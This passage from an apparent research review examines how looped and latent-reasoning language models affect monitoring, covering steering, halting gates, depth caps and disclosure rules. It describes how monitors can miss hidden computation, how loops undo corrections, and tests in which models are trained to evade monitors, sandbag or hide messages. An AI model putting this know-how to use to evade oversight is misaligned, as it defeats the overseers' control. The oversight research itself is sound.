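*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* ran Ouro for six loops, although Ouro was trained with four. The basic versions predicted the next word of a prompt best after three or four loops. In one test, the smaller model's accuracy then fell from 60.5% to 58.0%. Versions trained further for reasoning mostly did best after one or two loops. These losses are modest, and in the monitorability experiment described earlier, Ouro answered questions about as accurately with eight loops as with four. Huginn improved steadily up to 16 loops, but this did not test more loops than it was trained with, because its training used a random number that averaged 32.

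*Solve the Loop* (2026) proposes "attractor models", which repeat the update until the state has almost stopped changing, instead of looping a fixed number of times. If the state does settle, this would avoid stopping too early or running longer than needed.

More loops can also let a model solve longer problems than it trained on. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained small looped transformers on chains of up to 11 relations, like "the employer of the mother of Ann". They compared a model that rereads the puzzle in every loop with one that reads it only once. On chains of 14 relations, the rereading model still held the right intermediate result at every step.

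The model failed on chains of 29 relations, taking the correct next step in only 5.5% of cases between the 12th and 19th relations. The puzzle's length caused the failure, because the additional relations damaged the hidden state before the model reached those relations. The same model could handle the 12th to 19th relations in a shorter version of the puzzle, and when Liang and colleagues transplanted its hidden state from the shorter puzzle into the longer one, accuracy on these steps rose to 83.6%.

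Small error rates add up over a long chain. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it completes 11 steps 80% of the time and 29 steps 56% of the time. Liang and colleagues found little sign of recovery in either model, and their results suggest later steps are also less reliable than early ones, which would make the decline steeper.

A model that solves longer problems may still not follow the expected steps. In another task, the model repeatedly multiplies a running number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. If the next multiplier is 10, a running number of 3 becomes 31, and 8 becomes 81, which also leaves 31. The model can therefore reach the right answer without determining whether the earlier number was 3 or 8. Liang and colleagues found that some models answered longer problems correctly in tasks that allow such shortcuts,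 even though many intermediate results were hard to decode. Someone who assumed that these models carried out every step could wrongly predict their behaviour on a task without shortcuts.

### Why a stable loop can still be unpredictable

When a network has settled, an overseer can expect a few more steps to change little, but the settled state could be wrong. Which state the network reaches can also depend on tiny differences at the start, as in the two-state unit described earlier. An unstable loop, by contrast, can be easy to predict over a short run. With a = 1.1, a loop that starts at 0 always reaches 3.31 after three steps.

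The written tokens form a second loop, where small numerical differences can also matter. In the memory-rebuilding test described earlier, the rebuilt full-bandwidth transformer occasionally favoured a different next token from the original. If these disagreements were independent, a 420-token answer would contain at least one about 40% of the time. One different token can change the continuation, even if the hidden states remain stable. Ordinary models are also sensitive in this way.

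Stability therefore gives people a reason to think that the results of a test with 30 steps will also hold for 300. To learn what the system will do with those steps, they still have to test it on tasks like those it will face in use.

### Predicting a bias from the wiring

Researchers can sometimes use the direction of a network's connections to predict its behaviour before training begins. For example, in the audiovisual networks described earlier, from *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences*, the brain-like version kept its bias towards pictures when the researchers trained it to recognise sounds instead.

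The researchers compared the feedback network with a control that had the same connections between areas, all of them ascending. The two were about equally accurate in most tests, but the control's preference for pictures or sounds changed with the task and varied more across ten random starting points. Feedback made behaviour in ambiguous cases more consistent, a difference that a standard accuracy test would not have revealed. The feedback network's bias depended on descending input that multiplies existing activity, and it persisted when the researchers also let this input slightly activate neurons by itself.

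A predictable bias isn't always useful. When the networks had to switch between pictures and sounds, the brain-like one learned to ignore misleading sounds faster than the others but was slower to ignore misleading pictures.

The wiring also didn't fully determine which sense a network favoured, since a network with the connections between the senses reversed did not favour sounds in every task. The researchers attribute this to their sound data, which were less varied and easier to learn than the pictures. These networks also have only about 280,000 parameters, and a preference for one sense is far simpler than an AI agent's decision to follow or ignore an instruction.

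### Steering a state that goes round again

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) gives the usual method. Researchers average a layer's hidden states over examples of the behaviour they want, subtract the average over examples they don't want, and add the resulting vector v to the state while the model runs:

> x ← x + α·v

α sets the strength of the steering. If the average state is (3, 1) for formal answers and (1, 2) for casual ones, their difference v is (2, −1). With α = 0.5, adding αv changes a state of (1, 1) to (2, 0.5), which should make the answer more formal.

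Steering is imprecise even in networks without feedback. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that the effect of a fixed steering vector depends on the current state and on the computation that follows. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) used vectors to make models answer in a chosen language, but strong steering in late layers often made the text repetitive.

In a loop, the altered state comes back as input, which further complicates steering. Suppose someone adds 0.1 once to the value in the simple loop above. The change shrinks to 0.003 after five steps if a = 0.5, but grows to 1.7 after 30 steps if a = 1.1. If they instead add 0.1 at every step, the resting value shifts by 0.1/(1 − a), which is 0.2 for a = 0.5 and 1 for a = 0.9. The same vector can therefore be too weak in one loop and far too strong in another, and a strength that works for four steps may be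 wrong for 40.

Some trained networks remove disturbances quickly. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) added random noise to the hidden states of several small recurrent networks. In the networks whose update rule depended on the state, the noise shrank by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps. A single change made to steer such a network might fade in the same way.

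Deliberate edits to looped language models run into a similar problem. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) found directions for particular concepts in the hidden states of the larger Ouro model and of Huginn, and changed the states along them. Each Ouro loop rebuilds its internal concepts from the previous loop's nearly finished prediction. This tends to restore the original content, so they had to repeat an edit in every remaining loop.

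In Huginn, edits had an effect only within about two rounds, and changing the state just before the output worked as well as changing it all the way through. Huginn keeps recalculating its concepts from the prompt. This recalculation helped protect models of this kind from the noise described in the last section, which reached 50 times the size of the starting state in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*. But it can also undo an overseer's correction, making the loop harder to steer.

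The success of steering also depends on whether people redirect a concept the model has already computed or insert a new one. When Wang and Reid redirected concepts that Huginn had computed, it output a different concept in 98% of cases. When they inserted a concept from outside, Huginn output it in none of 97 attempts. Ouro could output inserted concepts, and they link this to the fact that developers trained it to make a readable prediction after every loop.

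Liang and colleagues show that steering can work very well when it acts on a signal the loop uses. In their rereading model, the state of each relation indicates whether the model has already used it. Their steering vector was the average difference between the states of used and unused relations. When they made the 14th relation in a chain look used, the model took the correct step only 9.4% of the time. Adding the vector restored this to 93.8%, the same as without interference, while a random vector of equal size had no effect.

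In the model that reads the puzzle once, a result can remain decodable after the model can no longer use it to take the next step. After several more loops, Liang and colleagues could still decode one such result correctly 96.9% of the time, but the probability of the right next step had fallen from 0.65 to 0.04. A monitor that checked only the decoded result would have missed this fault. Another vector repaired this fault too, raising the probability to 0.70.

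### Editing latent reasoning

Coconut and CODI let experimenters change one hidden state at a time. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, built versions on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far larger than the GPT-2 versions in earlier experiments. They tested three kinds of intervention and counted how often the final answer changed:

- Deleting all the hidden states changed 10.7% of answers.
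- Turning an early state towards one associated with the answer, without changing its size, changed 21.5%. A small step in the direction that made the correct answer likelier changed 24.1%.
- Replacing the hidden states with those from another problem changed 2.5%. Replacing a written chain of thought in the same way changed 95%.

Small edits can therefore change the answer, and did so more often than deleting the whole series, but they left at least three-quarters of answers unchanged. The experimenters could control the result much more through written reasoning. Chang and colleagues argue that transplanted hidden states carry a plan, because 48% of the transplants shifted the model towards the other problem's answer, compared with 30% for written reasoning. However, 48% is about what chance would produce if shifts towards and away from that answer were equally likely.

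They also used edits to improve accuracy on maths and common-sense questions, and gained between 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points. The largest gain, from 50.4% to 52.2% on school maths, came from the step towards the correct answer. As they describe it, this step only works if the correct answer is already known. Another method, which doesn't need the answer, moves the last two hidden states closer to those that written reasoning would produce, and gained 0.7 to 1.5 points. These are small improvements on questions with known answers, and the experiments didn't test whether such edits could stop a model from pursuing a harmful aim.

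### Loop count and halting gates

The number of loops is a more exact control than a steering vector. Whoever runs a looped model can set a maximum number of loops, which the model can't exceed if the software enforces it. This limits the hidden computation for each token but doesn't control what the model computes within that limit.

Behaviour also does not change smoothly with the number of loops, as the refusal and jailbreak tests on Ouro in the last section showed. Anyone who changes it should therefore repeat the safety tests.

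Some models have a halting gate, a small trained component that gives a probability of stopping after each loop. The software stops the model when the total probability of having stopped passes a threshold. Suppose the gate gives 0.2 after the first loop, then 0.5 and 0.6, each time assuming that the model has not stopped yet. The total is 0.2 after one loop, 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 after two and 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.84 after three. A threshold of 0.5 therefore stops the model after two loops, and a threshold of 0.8 after three. People still choose the threshold, but the amount of computation depends on the input.

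Simple rules can decide when a model should stop looping as well as a trained gate can. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, trained small models to solve arithmetic expressions with up to six loops. One model without a gate stopped when its top answer was far enough ahead of the second, and it reached 99% accuracy with an average of about 1.5 loops. The best models with a simple gate needed 2.8 loops to reach 95% and never reached 98%, and a more complex gate did no better.

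The main problem came from training the model with a gate. During training, a gate also determines how much the prediction after each loop counts, so it affects what the model learns to do in that loop. Popescu and colleagues added a new gate to the finished model that had trained without one, and it worked well. Adding a new gate to a model that had trained with one brought no improvement. A developer therefore can't assume that a halting gate only controls when the model stops.

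They also compared Ouro's own gate with simple rules, using two model sizes and six sets of questions. The best simple rule was more accurate in five of the 12 comparisons and used fewer loops in seven, although many differences were small. In speed tests on the smaller model, Ouro's gate made the model 1.24 to 1.58 times as fast but lowered its accuracy by 0.5 to 1.6 points.

A stopping rule can fail on unfamiliar questions. In *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, Pagadala (2026) chose stopping rules for the smaller Ouro model that were meant to lose at most one point of accuracy. A trained classifier met this limit on average in the main tests but lost 3.26 points on a set of questions about social situations that was not used to develop it. Ouro's own gate stayed within the limit on those questions. Which of the two saved more loops depended on how strictly Pagadala applied the limit when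 choosing the settings.

Ouro's published software shows why people should check what a control does. According to Pagadala, the software always runs all four loops, and the gate only selects which loop's result the model uses. So if Ouro were reported to have "stopped" after two loops, the hidden computation would still have continued through all four.

For latent feedback, the closest equivalent is an off switch. The full-bandwidth transformer can run without feedback using the same weights, but it scored 0.7 to 3.6 points lower that way in the four tests above. An operator could in principle accept the lower performance on sensitive tasks to close the hidden channel between tokens. However, Wang and colleagues tested how turning feedback off affects the model's skill, but not its safety. As with a change in the number of loops, a developer would have to check that the model's safety training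 still works with the feedback off.

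## What developers could disclose or limit

The three positions in this dispute lead to different rules. If feedback itself makes oversight harder, companies should limit how much of it they use. If capability and training matter more, a limit on architecture would miss most of the problem, so companies should instead measure how well people can monitor each finished model. Supporters of brain-like designs have reason to prefer building architectures that are easier to monitor from the start.

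### OpenAI's undefined limit

According to Gizmodo, OpenAI says in the Astra system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but doesn't explain how it would define that limit.

The choice of measure would matter a great deal, because Astra's results showed that monitoring of actions can improve while monitoring of the chain of thought gets worse. A model might stay within a limit on what all monitors catch together even if its chain of thought became useless. The starting point matters too, since the word "further" suggests that OpenAI would measure from Astra, in which case the decline from Sol to Astra wouldn't count. Outsiders would also need to know whether OpenAI would retrain a model that crossed the limit or just watch it more closely.

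OpenAI has been more specific about reporting. In March 2026, it committed to publishing chain-of-thought controllability alongside monitorability in the system cards of future frontier models. According to The Next Web, under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, monitorability reports also go to the AI Office, the regulator that oversees these models. The AI Office couldn't tell from a monitorability score alone how many loops a model runs. But the filing would be a suitable place to disclose such details, because a regulator can receive information that a company wouldn't want its competitors to see.

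### Disclosure and outside checks

In its September proposal, Redwood Research asks companies for regular, externally verified reports on how much hidden reasoning and hidden communication their architectures allow. Companies would also publish evidence on how monitorability varies with architecture and training, and a policy on designs that could allow much more hidden reasoning. The policy would state what evidence could be enough to approve such a design. Companies would also disclose roughly how much of their research effort goes into such designs.

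The reports would cover every internal general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Redwood includes prototypes because a company can abandon a design more easily early in development. Outside reviewers could check the reports without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. This would protect trade secrets, but the check would depend on employees being willing to speak.

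As an alternative to depth, Redwood suggests measuring whether a new method improves a model's ability without written reasoning more than it improves the model overall. In *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, Watts and Sokol (2026) write that ability without written reasoning had for years grown about half as fast as ability with it. If that pattern holds, a change that raises a model's usual score by 4 points should raise its score without written reasoning by about 2, and a rise of 6 would be a warning. Astra would probably fail this test, since Watts and Sokol think it broke the trend.

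draganover proposes that all leading developers publish how their models' perplexity relates to the length of task they can do without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done. This would help separate the effects of architecture from other causes. If a looped model could do much longer tasks than its perplexity predicts, its loops would be one possible explanation.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, chose five indicators from 21 candidates:

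- access for qualified outsiders to raw chains of thought and relevant details of the architecture
- how easily a person can follow the text, on a scale from 0 to 4
- how well the text reflects the model's actual reasoning
- the share of harmful behaviour that monitors miss
- how much better monitors do with the chain of thought than with actions alone

Outsiders need the raw text to verify the other four indicators. Davies and Bearman found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had together reported on every indicator, but no single company had reported on all of them.

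Architectural information is the most sensitive of these disclosures. Anthropic has said it would generally seek to share such information with external evaluators if it is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns that the risk of leaks is high. Davies and Bearman recommend that evaluators inside the companies, or an independent verification organisation, repeat the pair's audit with deeper access than the public has.

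Outsiders can test whether a model is hard to monitor without knowing its architecture. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's own tests of models before release. OpenAI has also published most of the data behind its monitorability scores and code for calculating them, as Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. Anyone with access to a model's raw chains of thought can therefore repeat many of the tests. If a model is hard to monitor, though, the results would not show whether loops are the reason.

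The reported results would also depend on which tests a company chose. In the Ouro experiment, doubling the loops hardly changed the average score until the researchers told the models to hide something, so a company that tested only without that instruction could have reported almost no decline. Redwood addresses this by testing models under increasing pressure. Testers give the model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, then measure how often it completes the side task without a monitor noticing. They first ask it to avoid detection, then search for the prompt that helps it most, and finally train it to evade the monitor. They include training because a model might otherwise underperform on purpose.

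Davies and Bearman deliberately don't prescribe particular tests. This lets companies adopt better methods and makes it harder to tune a model to a known test, but it also makes companies difficult to compare. A common set of tests would make comparison easier, and including some that only the reviewers know in advance would limit such tuning.

Disclosure doesn't reduce a model's performance, which makes it easier for companies to accept, but it also leaves them free to ignore bad results. Davies and Bearman point out that OpenAI released Astra despite reporting its decline, so pressure on a company's reputation may not be enough.

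### A cap on depth

A stricter rule would limit hidden computation directly. Sheffield and colleagues propose that companies report NLS depth, the longest chain of steps between readable outputs. They don't propose a cap, but the measure would suit one because developers can calculate it before training. According to the paper, existing consumer AI models can work out a bound reasonably close to the best possible if given the paper and a description of the architecture. An auditor with access to the design could therefore check a company's figure with little effort.

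Suppose the cap were 34,000, twice the level that no open model with written reasoning exceeds. The full-bandwidth transformer, at about 1,800 steps per pass, would break it after 19 tokens. Many loops could still fit. Take a looped model with 48 layers, hidden states of 2,048 numbers and a maximum text length of 65,536 tokens. By the formula given earlier, one pass has a depth of

> 48 × (4 × 11 + 16 + 17) = 3,696

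Eight loops would bring this to 29,568, which is under the cap. The larger Ouro model also has 48 layers, and its written reasoning was less revealing with eight loops than with four. A single cap for all models therefore allows small ones to loop many times before they reach it.

The table compares this cap with two other possible rules.

| Model | Cap of 34,000 | Ban on hidden feedback between tokens | Monitorability test |
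|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige, two loops | Pass | Pass | Pass; among the easiest to monitor |
| Ouro, eight loops | Probably pass | Pass | Lower average than with four loops |
| Astra | Unknown | Unknown | Fail if it has to match Sol |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | Fail | Fail | Unknown |
| DiffusionGemma | Fail, unless its vectors count as readable | Unclear, since its vectors pass between revisions | About the same as Gemma 4 |

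Astra's result under the cap is unknown because Pachocki gave its depth only relative to GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's best earlier models.

How much developers would lose under a cap depends on how useful feedback is in large models. In small models, latent feedback cut computation by up to 48% at a fixed model size, and a developer under the cap would give up any similar reduction in large ones. The cap would have little effect on ordinary models for now, because at past rates their depth takes three to four years to double.

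One objection is that a cap could rule out harmless designs. A cap of 12,000, for example, would exclude DeepSeek-V4-Pro because of its harmless rescaling procedure alone. Under Redwood's policy proposal, a deep architecture would instead trigger further tests, and the company could still use it if the tests went well. That makes the rule fairer but brings back the dispute over which tests to trust.

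A cap on NLS depth would also miss losses of monitorability caused by training. Reinforcement learning doesn't change NLS depth, but the November study by Pachocki and his colleagues found that it can give a model more control over its chain of thought. Sheffield and colleagues accept this and want companies to report depth in addition to measuring monitorability. They also suspect that the damage from reinforcement learning will be easier to repair in models with little hidden depth.

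A company could exploit a loophole by training a shallow model on the outputs of a deep one. The shallow model might then pick up skills it couldn't have developed alone, such as hiding messages in its text, so Sheffield and colleagues want companies to disclose this kind of training. The operator of a looped model could also increase its depth after approval by raising the number of loops. The researchers think the most important figure to track is the greatest depth used in practice, but they also see value in reporting the greatest depth at which the model still works well.

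### Limits on designs or on results

Before Astra's release, the online debate *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* compared rules about architecture with rules about results. Under the opening proposal, companies could use a model internally only if it couldn't complete sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it, even when testers helped it do its best. The monitor could use any interpretability tool the company uses in practice. A model with latent feedback would pass if the company could read its hidden states well enough. If a model failed, the company could improve its monitoring or undo the change that caused the failure.

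A critic in the debate replied that undoing the change would mean repeating a very expensive training run, after many people had worked hard on a model they wanted to release. The critic thought the company would be tempted to dispute the test or settle for a partial repair. The critic also argued that sabotage tests cover only behaviour that somebody thought to test for, whereas people reading a chain of thought can notice things they weren't looking for.

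The harm might also appear only after a company has come to depend on the new design. Suppose models with an ordinary design can do 4-minute tasks without written reasoning, and this task length doubles with each generation, to 8 and then 16 minutes. With the new design, the length also starts at 4 minutes but triples, to 12 and then 36. A test of the first generation would find no difference, but by the third, models with the new design could do tasks more than twice as long.

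The defence of rules about results was that companies are easier to persuade to drop a design once there is clear evidence of harm. The critic agreed that evidence would help but doubted it would arrive in time, and suggested combining both kinds of rule. The argument for acting early is strongest for feedback between tokens, where hidden depth grows with every token. When the number of loops is fixed, developers can test each increase in that number before making the next.

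A company that adopts a limit alone could give its competitors an advantage, so Kokotajlo asked for an industry-wide standard. Pachocki has called for international coordination on safety. Mowshowitz summarizes Pachocki's essay as saying that OpenAI is prepared to hold back further scaling on its own, but that enforcing formal safety standards will take broader measures. Such a general standard wouldn't necessarily restrict loops. Not everyone at OpenAI wants companies to coordinate on preserving readable reasoning, as Achiam's objection showed.

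The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, suggests in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that companies might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its chain of thought much harder to read. The Forum calls this one consideration among many, so a company could follow the advice and still choose the less readable design. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) are firmer in *Suspicious Minds*, published in Lawfare, arguing that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI.

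Davies and Bearman argue that disclosure could help developers coordinate. Most leading developers seem to value monitorability, but each may hesitate to make sacrifices for it without knowing that the others are doing the same. Shared reports would give them some assurance, but only if outsiders can verify the reports.

### Designs built to be monitored

Watts and Sokol propose an architecture that would give overseers a signal even if the chain of thought became useless. Many current models send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks. In their design, developers would decide what some of these subnetworks specialise in, so a monitor could tell, without reading any text, which abilities the model was using.

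The first part of the model, called the commander, would do general planning and contain labelled subnetworks for skills such as deception and long-term strategy. It would send each token to a general module or to specialist modules, such as those for virology or hacking. A final part would process their output. A monitor would check for suspicious combinations, such as planning to avoid detection together with virology. It could raise an alarm, switch off the specialist module or restrict the model's tools.

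To confine each ability to its own module, developers would label the training data and limit what other parts of the network learn from it. An auditor could check this by switching off the virology module and asking the model virology questions. If it still answered well, other parts of the network had learned virology too, and the model could use that knowledge without triggering the alarm.

False alarms are another risk, since a model might use its deception subnetworks to judge whether a web page is deceptive. Harmless tasks should set off a combination of signals less often than a single one. If 1% of harmless tasks set off the deception signal and 1% set off the hacking signal independently, only one in 10,000 would set off both. But the two signals are related in legitimate security work, where a tester may have to think like an attacker.

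Watts and Sokol have not yet tested the design, but they expect the loss of performance to be tolerable. The design could also save money on monitoring. They cite cases in which language-model monitors added 20% to the cost of running a model. The signal might still be available if loops were added, because a monitor could record which modules the model used in every round.

Developers could also make the feedback itself readable, and DiffusionGemma is a working example. Reducing its feedback vectors to a few likely words did not hurt its performance, so a narrower feedback channel need not make a model perform worse.

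Developers could also build shallower models that have to write more of their reasoning down. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that a smaller model that reasons for longer can be easier to monitor than a larger one but takes more computation to run. Another drawback, according to *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, is that reinforcement learning scales much less well in small models.
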